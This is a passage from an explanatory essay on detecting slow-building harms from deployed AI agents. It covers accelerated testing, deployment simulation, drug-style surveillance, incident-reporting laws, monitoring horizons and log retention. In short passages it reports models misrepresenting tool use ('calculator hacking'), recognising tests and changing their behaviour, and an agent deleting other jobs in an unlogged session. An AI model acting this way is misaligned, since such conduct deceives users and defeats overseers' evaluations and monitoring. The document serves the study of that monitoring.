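AF = exp(11,605 × E × (1/T1 − 1/T2))

T1 is the temperature in normal use and T2 is the temperature in the test, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). E is the activation energy in electronvolts, which measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature, and 11,605 is a physical constant.

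Suppose a chip works at 55°C, engineers test it at 125°C, and E is 0.7. The exponent is then about 4.35 and the factor about 78, so a 1,000-hour test, or six weeks, represents nearly nine years of use. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives 77 for the same values. The result is very sensitive to E. If E were actually 0.6, the factor would be only 42, and the test would represent less than five years.

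The heat also has to cause the same kind of failure as normal use. ASTM, a standards organisation, calls this assumption crucial to the final estimate. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. When the engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use. Escobar and Meeker also cite Evans, who considers acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but warns that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination".

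Other tests stress a product until it breaks, just to find its weak points. Engineers can't use the results to predict how often the product will fail in normal use, and some of the failures would never occur there. Red-teaming an agent has the same limitation.

### What could play the part of temperature

Some software ages too. A program with a memory leak keeps reserving memory without releasing it, until it slows down or crashes. Such failures are hard to study because they usually take a long time to appear, as Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010) point out in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*. *Injecting memory leaks to accelerate software failures* (2011) describes an experiment that made a simulated online bookstore use up memory faster, so that it failed sooner, and measured the time to failure at several rates.

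Matias, Barbetta and Trivedi (2010) cut the time for a web server experiment by a factor of almost 685, while Matias and Trivedi (2011) report a factor of about seven in *Accelerated life tests and software aging*.

An agent has many ways to age, and each would need its own accelerator. The table gives some possibilities.

| Slow harm | How a tester might speed it up | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
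| Temporary files fill the disk | Make each file ten times as large | Very little, if file size affects nothing else |
| A summary drops a rule | Shrink the context so that compaction happens more often | Shorter summaries may lose different things |
| Wrong records lead to more wrong records | Plant errors at the start | The agent's own errors may be of another kind |
| Reviewers stop checking carefully | Send them more changes each day | They may approve changes from tiredness, not trust |

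Pressure from users may not be a reliable general way to speed up the failures of long use. An agent that breaks a rule after 50 demands in an hour may have given in to persuasion, and might never break that rule in three months without such pressure. A tester would need some long runs to find out whether the pressure had caused the same failure as ordinary use.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

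In June 2026, OpenAI announced a method that puts a new model into situations from an older model's real use, without speeding anything up. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a model will misbehave in real use. They pick ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user. The candidate model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for each kind of bad behaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. If 20 replies in 100,000 show a behaviour, the researchers forecast the same rate in real use. After release, they check the forecast by applying the same graders to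 real conversations.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common 12 times (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so 7 times (54%). Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

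Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of the behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so forecasts that were all wrong by a factor of two or three could still produce a high correlation.

A harder test is to compare the simulation with a simple guess that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this guess in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of them. Developers most need to know about these changes before release, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

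The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulated setup and the real ChatGPT, and OpenAI may be able to fix those differences. They also found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

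Another error is more relevant to slow harms. The simulation forecast that replies encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance on the model would occur at a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 32.1. Some forecasts unrelated to relationships were off by as much, so this error doesn't show that reliance had built up over time. But if it had, a simulation of single replies could easily have missed it.

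The check after GPT-5.4's release was also short, covering only the second and third weeks after launch, so it can't show whether the forecasts would still have been accurate months later. With earlier models, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to its instructions may explain part of that.

### Simulating an agent's tools

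An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

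As a check on realism, GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one and guessed which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it, close to the 50% that random guessing would give.

A simulation can look realistic and still be wrong about what an action would do. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) reports that agents often succeeded when a language model simulated their environment, but that substantially fewer of their action sequences worked in the real one. The model could invent a result for an impossible action and then stay consistent with it. This is harder to avoid in long runs because the model has to keep track of everything that has happened so far, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out.

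### Why a single reply can't show what builds up

Suppose a developer replays the library agent's 2,160 wake-ups with a new model, and at wake-up 300 the new model writes a false note. A grader may catch the note, but the new model never has to work from it, because at wake-up 301 it receives the old model's notes instead. The same happens at every wake-up, so replaying more of them doesn't test how the new model handles its own earlier mistakes.

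Deployment simulation therefore works best for events that have a constant hazard and are common enough to appear in the sample. It can also show how a new model continues an old model's history, which matters because some models inherit drift. It can't show a hazard that rises because of the new model's own writing, or gradual changes in how users treat that model.

In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts. But they were forecasting how often individual chat replies would be bad, and a few more turns may make little difference to that. The result is weak evidence about an agent that edits the same files for weeks.

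### Starting from an aged state

A tester can let an agent's state build up first, then run a short test on it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) did this with agents' memories in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They gave agents 50 to 200 sessions of generated conversation, in which some facts changed and others were easy to confuse. They periodically asked the agents questions with known answers. Accuracy generally fell as the sessions accumulated, although the models' weights stayed the same.

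The researchers could also find out why an answer was wrong. They first gave the agent the relevant entries from its memory, then the relevant parts of the original conversations. If only the original conversations led to the right answer, the agent had failed to store the fact properly. In other runs, they replaced the model that maintained the memory and compared the results with those of otherwise identical runs that kept the original model. Systems in which the model kept rewriting the memory lost facts after the replacement, while systems that stored entries and searched them were nearly unaffected. A company could run the same comparison before upgrading the model behind the library agent.

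This kind of test can reveal thresholds and hazards that depend on the contents of memory. It is weaker at revealing feedback, because Zhu and colleagues fixed the conversations in advance, so a wrong answer in session 50 had no effect on session 51.

An agent's code can also cause problems later, even if it passes its tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed parts of real programs, had agents rewrite them, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave agents the same follow-up task on either the rewritten code or the human original. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7. The largest exception was a gain of 6.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on only 16 tasks. Each agent tried each task once,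 so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

This gives some support to the feedback loop that Carlucci and colleagues could only propose, in which agents build on their own earlier code. Standard measures of code complexity explained little of the drop. Subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more, so a tester who tracked only complexity could miss the problem.

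The experiment covered one round of rewriting, so it can't show whether the disadvantage grows. *SlopCodeBench* comes closer to testing this, because its agents repeatedly extend their own code as the requirements change.

A short test of a new kind of agent can't start from week-ten notes, because none exist yet. Notes from earlier deployments may come from a different model, and a collection of week-ten notes leaves out every agent that failed before week ten.

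### Simulated calendars

Running an agent on a simulated calendar shortens the test by skipping the waiting, much like testing a washing machine by running 112 loads a week. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), an agent runs a firm for 90 simulated days. Each business command takes 30 simulated minutes of a ten-hour working day, so the agent can give at most 20 a day. Overnight, the simulator calculates sales and writes off expired stock.

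Simulating a long period in a short test can reveal cumulative harm, thresholds and latent harm, but only if the designers have built in the consequences. *YC-Bench* (2026), for example, simulates a year at a startup but lets the agent see only its last 20 turns. An agent that doesn't write down which clients are hostile will repeat its costly mistakes with them. But if the designers of a simulated company never considered backups, an agent could disable them on the first day without any consequence in the test.

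Idle time also matters, as it does for a toaster that needs to cool down. While the library agent is idle, engineers fix some of its mistakes and customers decide whether to come back. A simulator that leaves this out reproduces 90 days of the agent's work but not what other people would do during that time.

Many simulated businesses put little pressure on the agent and change little over time. *FM-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier simulations because nothing in them works against the agent, and instead has 15 frontier models run rival clubs for 20 seasons. According to *MerchantBench* (2026), a long run means little if products and demand never change, so demand in its online shop varies over the 365-day run.

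A poor result in a long simulation may also have causes other than its length. *CEO-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated company that normally runs for 500 days. Even in a 50-day run, every model tested finished with less cash than it started with, so testers need a short version as a control. Changing the harness also made a large difference, with agents in Claude Code and Codex taking far fewer turns per simulated day and doing worse.

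### When the agent recognises the test

Replaying real conversations makes it much harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones, but at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, gives an idea of how much suspicion could affect test results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a fifth of all episodes, the measured unsafe rate would be 36% instead of 39%. But suspicion doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model suspected a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to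 pour a liquid, and poured it.

Models in *SayDo* mentioned a possible test less often in longer interactions. They did so in 19% of single-turn episodes but only 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. They also rarely commented that the setting was simulated, though the images didn't look like photographs.

Months in a simulated company could still give an agent more clues that it is being tested, such as customers who repeat themselves. If it began to suspect a test on day 40 and became more careful, the tester would see the hazard fall over time and might wrongly conclude that long runs were safe. Checking the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion would help only partly. In OpenAI's tests for scheming (secretly working against developers), GPT-5.2 mentioned a test in its reasoning in 27% of runs, but when asked directly, it identified 99.99% of the transcripts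 as tests.

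## Drug and device surveillance as a template

If no test before release catches every harm, someone has to look for the rest afterwards. Drug regulators have long done this, because they approve medicines knowing that some serious side effects will appear only later. Trials before approval are fairly small and short, and they leave out many of the people who will eventually take the drug. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, trials with 5,000 patients in total have a 61% chance of producing no cases, but a million patients would have about 100.

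Sandra Kweder, then a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told the Senate in 2004 that trials before approval don't always reveal the full extent of a drug's risks. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harm that those trials missed, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

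### Reports from doctors and patients

In spontaneous reporting, doctors and patients tell a regulator when they suspect a drug has caused harm. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that for medical devices in the United States, manufacturers and importers also have to report. People can report any kind of harm, so the regulator, unlike most testers, doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

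Most harms never reach the regulator. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, so 30 reports would stand for more than 300 cases. Reporting systems are also poor at detecting harms that are delayed or that often have other causes. A doctor whose 75-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Similarly, an engineer who finds a wrong price in the company's records in week ten may blame a colleague's typing rather than the agent.

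### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators look for patterns by comparing what people report about different drugs. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a/n) / (c/m)

Here n is the number of reports about one product, and a is how many of them concern a particular harm. For all other products together, m is the number of reports and c is how many concern the same harm.

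Suppose a reporting system for agents has received 1,000 reports about one agent, 30 of them about silent data loss. It has also received 20,000 reports about all other agents, 100 of them about silent data loss. Then

PRR = (30/1,000) / (100/20,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb is to investigate a result if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the numbers differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic here is above 90.

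This is a signal, not a rate, because the ratio compares reports with other reports and doesn't account for how much people use each agent. Suppose this agent has run for 10 million hours and the others for 20 million. Users would then have reported data loss three times per million hours for this agent and five times for the others. The ratio is high only because this agent's users report few other problems. If its developer fixed half of those other problems and the reports about them halved, the ratio would rise to about 12, even though the agent would lose data no more often.

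The ratio also can't show a harm that all agents cause equally. If people check less carefully no matter which agent they work with, the ratio for missed errors would stay near 1.

### Searching records for harm

In active surveillance, a regulator searches existing records without waiting for reports. The FDA's Sentinel system does this with data held by health insurers and hospitals. Each partner keeps its data in a common format, runs the FDA's query on its own computers and returns summary results. A query might compare heart attacks among people who started a new painkiller with those among similar people who started an old one. The records include patients who took the drug without coming to harm, so the FDA can calculate the rate of harm.

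A similar query for agents might count the companies that have used an agent for more than 60 days and have gone a week without a working backup. This could find a disabled backup before anyone lost data, but only if someone had thought to check backups.

The FDA can also require studies after approval to collect long-term safety data. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* gives implantable heart devices and automated insulin delivery systems as examples of products that may need them. Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique identifier, with one part for the model and another for details such as the batch or serial number. Registries, which follow patients with a particular kind of device, can use it to identify the exact model of a hip implant that fails after eight years. If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator can change the product's label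 or restrict its use, or the company can withdraw it.

### How Merck came to withdraw rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. The FDA approved it in May 1999. According to Kweder, about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

A later trial, VIGOR, compared rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen over an average of about seven months. Non-fatal heart attacks occurred in 18 of the 4,047 patients on rofecoxib and 4 of the 4,029 on naproxen, according to figures in *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the finding and advised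 against long-term use of the 50 mg dose given in VIGOR.

From August 2001 the FDA also helped to fund a study of patient records at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation. The researchers first presented results in August 2004 and reported a higher risk at 50 mg.

The evidence that ended sales came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Between February 2000 and November 2001, they enrolled 2,586 patients at 108 centres and randomly assigned them to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or an identical-looking placebo for three years. Outside experts who didn't know which treatment a patient had received decided which reported events were thrombotic (caused by blood clots, including heart attacks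 and most strokes).

The researchers stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

| Period | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
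| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that the drug may have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. They applied the excess found in the APPROVe trial, 16 events per 1,000 patients, to everyone who took the drug. The estimate is probably too high, because many people would have taken it for much less time than the trial's patients.

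### Did the extra risk begin only after 18 months?

Bresalier and colleagues concluded that the extra risk became apparent after 18 months of treatment. If the risk began then, no trial shorter than 18 months could have found it, however many patients took part. If the relative risk was the same from the start, following about 12,800 patients for six months would have provided as many patient-years as APPROVe and roughly as good a chance of finding the problem. Whether many short runs of an agent can replace a long one likewise depends on whether the risk is present from the start or begins only later.

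In 2006 Merck found an error in the analysis. To test whether the relative risk had changed over time, the researchers had used time itself, although their published method specified its logarithm. According to The Pharma Letter, the p-value was 0.01 with the method they used and 0.07 with the one they had specified. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the relative risk had stayed constant. HealthDay reported that the *New England Journal of Medicine* then published a correction deleting the claim of similar event rates in the first 18 months.

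Merck (2006) maintained that the error didn't change the results and that the increase began after 18 months. The journal's statistical consultant replied that the data couldn't show that a shorter course was safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006). Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, argued that the two groups began to diverge within four to six months. In CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*, he described the supposed delay as a key legal defence for Merck, which faced more than 11,500 lawsuits.

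Patients who left the trial make the timing harder to judge. About 32% of the rofecoxib group and 25% of the placebo group stopped treatment early, and the original analysis left out events more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports a longer follow-up that covered 84% of the participants and aimed to track them for at least a year after treatment stopped. It counted heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths, and found 59 events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change substantially over time, which is compatible with an early increase.

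The original figures were already weak evidence of a delay. The 95% interval for the relative risk in the first 18 months reaches 2.15, so rofecoxib could have doubled the risk from the first day. Most of the apparent change came from the placebo group, whose rate fell from 1.13 to 0.38 between the two halves of the trial, while the rate on rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. A p-value of 0.07 doesn't prove that the relative risk was constant, but rofecoxib is a poor example of a harm that takes 18 months to begin.

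### Whether health records could have revealed the risk sooner

Moslemzadeh and colleagues looked for the risk in the records of British family doctors. They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped taking the drug more than six months earlier. The researchers could have detected a difference with three years of data.

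Another analysis compared each patient's use of rofecoxib shortly before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. It found an 83% higher risk and would have revealed the problem after two years, in May 2001. But this method can exaggerate the risk of a new drug, because patients become more likely to be using the drug over time as more people start to take it, whether or not it does harm.

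The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to examine. That matters less here than it usually would, because VIGOR had already given regulators a reason to look at heart attacks. MDedge reports that other researchers pooled 30 of the trials and argued that the risk was evident years before the withdrawal. Merck called their methods flawed, and all of these researchers had worked as consultants for people suing the company.

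### Can surveillance of this kind work for agents?

Regulators need to know how many people have used a product and for how long. Developers who run agents on their own servers could count usage more accurately than drug companies, because a pharmacy's records don't show whether a patient took the pills. Developers may have no count at all if customers download their models and run them on their own machines. Even an accurate total of agent-hours is not enough to measure slow harms. Suppose customers install 10,000 agents and only 200 still have their original notes after 90 days. If three of those 200 then fail, their failure rate is 1.5%, but dividing by all 10,000 would give 0.03%.

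Surveillance also needs a product that stays the same long enough to study. If a developer replaces an agent's model every two months, no version will run for 90 days. An identifier for agents could have two parts, like the one for medical devices. One part would give the versions of the model and harness, and the other would identify the installation and give the date its notes began. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in hospitals, similarly ties monitoring data to explicit versions.

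If analysts treat every version as a separate product, however, they may miss a signal. Thirty reports of data loss spread evenly over 15 versions come to only two per version, below the usual minimum of three. Analysts would also have to group versions that share a model or a harness.

People need common names for what they report. Drug regulators use a standard dictionary of medical terms, but two engineers might call the same problem "data loss" and "a failed sync". Cumulative harm is even harder to report because there may be no event to name. Companies could agree on limits and treat crossing one as an event. For example, an engineer might file a report when pages load 20% more slowly than on the day the agent was installed, or when a permission exception has been open for 30 days.

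Someone also has to be willing, or obliged, to report the harm. A customer is usually the first to see it but may not want to admit that an agent has corrupted the company's accounts. Software could write some reports automatically, as *ClinGuard*'s system can when its monitor blocks a serious error. But these reports would leave out silent failures, which the monitor doesn't detect.

Finding the cause of a harm may be easier for agents than for drugs, because a developer can rerun a saved copy of an agent with and without its notes. This won't work if the developer has retired the model, and it is much less useful when people changed, such as reviewers who had come to trust the agent.

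### Proposals for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses adverse event reporting for AI, modeled on existing systems for vaccines, aircraft, cars and cyberattacks. Some of these systems encourage people to come forward by accepting anonymous or confidential reports or, in aviation, by giving them limited immunity from enforcement. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes combining reports from individual users to evaluate AI systems after release.

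The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI list seven elements of responsible AI use in healthcare, including voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events. All these schemes depend on someone noticing a problem and connecting it with the AI system, so problems are likely to be under-reported, as they are in drug surveillance.

### Legal duties in Europe

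Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of linking them to the system. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights.

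In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. Digital Policy Alert, however, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to AI in such products since 2 August 2026. The sources may differ because these articles are in a different chapter of the AI Act from the main high-risk requirements.

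Systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so companies will have to decide whether a new model counts as such a change. The EU's AI Office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and it will receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

An agent that only upgrades a shop's software libraries probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 72 would not require anyone to monitor it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, regardless of how a customer uses the model.

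### Legal duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

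Critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths that result from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after an amendment, largely follows the wording of California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). IRMI notes that members of the public will also be able to report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at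 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Outside researchers will find it hard to look for patterns in the Californian reports. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on the incidents it receives.

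### Whether these duties would catch slow harm

The two state laws would miss nearly all slow harm because they are designed for sudden disasters. Suppose agents gradually corrupt the records of 1,000 companies, costing each one $2 million. The total loss is $2 billion, but California's SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident towards its $1 billion threshold. New York requires a report to include the date of the incident, which a gradual decline doesn't have. California's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so the law sets no limit on how long a harm can go unnoticed.

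Article 73 is broader because it includes indirect harm and sets no minimum amount for serious damage to property. A provider could report harm that had built up over months, but someone would first have to recognise it and link it to the system.

Article 72 comes closest to active surveillance, because providers have to collect data even if nobody has complained. Suppose an agent that screens job applications becomes slightly more likely each month to reject older applicants. A provider whose monitoring plan includes rejection rates by age could notice the trend within the first year. If the plan covers only crashes and complaints, the provider could follow it exactly and still miss the change.

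## How long to monitor deployed agents, and what to record

The monitoring horizon is the span of an agent's past behaviour that a monitor evaluates together. A provider that tracks how often its agent rejects older applicants will notice a slow change only if it compares this month's rate with one from long enough ago. A monitor that checks each command separately and keeps no record of past ones has a horizon of one action, even if it runs for years.

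### Four monitoring horizons

| Monitoring horizon | What it can detect | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| One action | An act that is harmful by itself, such as deleting a database | Steps that look harmless one at a time |
| One session | Steps that together get round a limit, or a rule lost in a summary during the session | Anything that depends on earlier sessions |
| One agent over months | A rising hazard, goal drift, accumulating errors and permissions, a disk that is slowly filling | Changes too rare to show up in one agent |
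| All users of one model | A small rise in a rare failure, or harm spread over many customers | A slow change in a few agents, which the average hides |

Monitoring each action separately is enough to catch a rare event whose probability stays constant over time, if the harm is obvious from the action. OpenAI's trajectory monitor, added after its long-running model misbehaved, covers a longer span of activity. Latent harm may require monitoring over months, because the cause and the damage can be that far apart. A monitor that covers only one week would miss the connection between the permission exception the library agent received in week two and the mistake it made in week ten.

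A monitor can also miss a slow change if it compares each week only with the week before. Suppose the agent's upgrades make the website ten milliseconds slower every week. That change is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, but after 13 weeks, a comparison with the day the company installed the agent would show a slowdown of 130 milliseconds.

Operators have little guidance on how long to monitor agents or what to record. Rao, Keller and colleagues collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants for NIST and reviewed 87 papers (*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026). How often to monitor was still an open question, and participants described long-term tracking as necessary but difficult.

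### Adding up evidence of a change

Suppose an operator's agents cause one incident per 1,000 sessions, and an update doubles that rate. A single day with unusually many incidents is weak evidence of the change, because such days also happen by chance. In sequential detection, the operator adds up the evidence day by day until it crosses a threshold.

A standard method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total that never goes below zero. Each incident adds ln(2), or about 0.69, because an incident is twice as likely at the new rate as at the old one. Each session without an incident subtracts about 0.001. At the old rate, 1,000 sessions lower the total by about 0.31 on average, so it stays near zero, while at the new rate they raise it by about 0.39.

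If h is the total at which the alarm sounds, then approximately

Sessions between false alarms = 1,000 × (exp(h) − h − 1)/0.31

Sessions needed to detect the change = 1,000 × (h − 1 + exp(−h))/0.39

An operator who runs 5,000 sessions a day and accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days can set h at about 7.3, and will detect the doubling after about 16,000 sessions, or just over three days. An operator who runs 50 sessions a day and also accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days can set h at about 3, and will detect the doubling after only about 5,200 sessions, but those sessions take more than three months.

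| One false alarm every | Average delay with 50 sessions a day | Average delay with 5,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About 30 days | 2 days |
| 1,000 days | About 100 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 days | About 210 days | 4.5 days |

Reducing false alarms delays detection, and the delay is much longer for small operators. If the developer replaces the model every two months, the operator with 50 sessions a day usually won't detect the change before the next version arrives.

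These delays are accurate only if someone recognises each incident on the day it happens. If silent data loss takes 60 days to notice, the operator has to add 60 days to the delay. The method also assumes that incidents are independent, so one broken server that causes ten incidents in an afternoon could set off a false alarm.

### What pooling can reveal or hide

A hundred operators with 50 sessions a day each could pool their data and detect the doubling in about three days instead of 100. They would need to share only daily counts of sessions and incidents for each version of the agent, not transcripts.

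Pooling helps only if the rate has risen for everyone. If it doubles for one of the hundred operators, the pooled rate rises from 1 to 1.01 per 1,000, a change too small to notice. Pooling can also hide a danger that grows with an agent's age. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 daily sessions come from agents that have kept their notes for more than 60 days, and only those agents become twice as likely to cause an incident. The pooled rate would barely change, but a separate CUSUM for these older agents should detect the increase in about 67 days. This is another reason to record when each agent's notes began.

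### What to record

Suppose the library agent's upgrade breaks the payment page in week ten, and an engineer wants to know why. The log of that session will show which command the agent ran, but tracing the cause further back requires several records that an ordinary session log may leave out.

The log should record the version of the model, the harness and the standing instructions, since any of them may have changed in week eight. The engineer also needs the notes file as it was at that wake-up, because the agent has rewritten it since. With a list of permissions, including when each was granted and by whom, the engineer would find the exception from week two. For changes to outside systems, the log should include the previous value, so that the engineer can see what changed and undo it.

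The last thing to record is the correction. When the engineer repairs the page, the record of the repair should link to the wake-up that caused the damage. Otherwise that upgrade will stay logged as a success. These links would also let the company measure its correction rate.

Storage is a minor obstacle for one agent. If each step leaves ten kilobytes of new text, the library agent's 32,400 steps over 90 days take up about 324 megabytes. Combining the records is harder. Rao and colleagues found that logs are often scattered across separate systems, and a company's record of its own repairs may be in a different system from the developer's record of the session.

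Missing records can leave the cause of a harm permanently uncertain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because neither logging nor monitoring covered the session. People discovered the deletion when they noticed that jobs were missing.

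### How long to keep the logs

The retention period limits how far back a monitor can look. According to the same blog post, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. One reason is that attackers can spread their work over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic reports that it caught several attacks made through compromised accounts only by examining many requests over time.

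The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Article 19), and so must the companies that use the systems (Article 26).

Known delays are often longer than 30 days, and some are longer than six months.

| Case | Time before discovery | Would a 30-day log still cover the start? | Would a six-month log? |
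|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Probably not | Yes |
| Backup failure in Wu's personal assistant | 60 days | No | Yes |
| Claude models reach real systems during evaluations, from April 2026 | About three months | No | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 does the same, January 2026 | More than six months | No | No |
| Anthropic's safety filters are off for contractors | About 11 months | No | No |

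The two rows on Claude models concern evaluations that accidentally had internet access. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, as a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, points out. The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, discovered the January incident, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. This was possible only because Anthropic had kept its own evaluation records. A 30-day limit on them would have erased the evidence months earlier.

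In the contractor case, a setting that switched off the filters for biological weapons also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic could find such conversations later only by going back to the raw transcripts. It did this with a newer model and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to the blog post. A log of alerts alone would not have helped, because there were no alerts.

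Operators could keep full transcripts, which are bulky and sensitive, for perhaps six months or a year. They could keep a compact history of versions, permissions, changes and corrections for as long as the agent runs and for some time afterwards, because a disabled backup or an expiring certificate can do harm after the agent stops running.

### What developers disclose about their own agents

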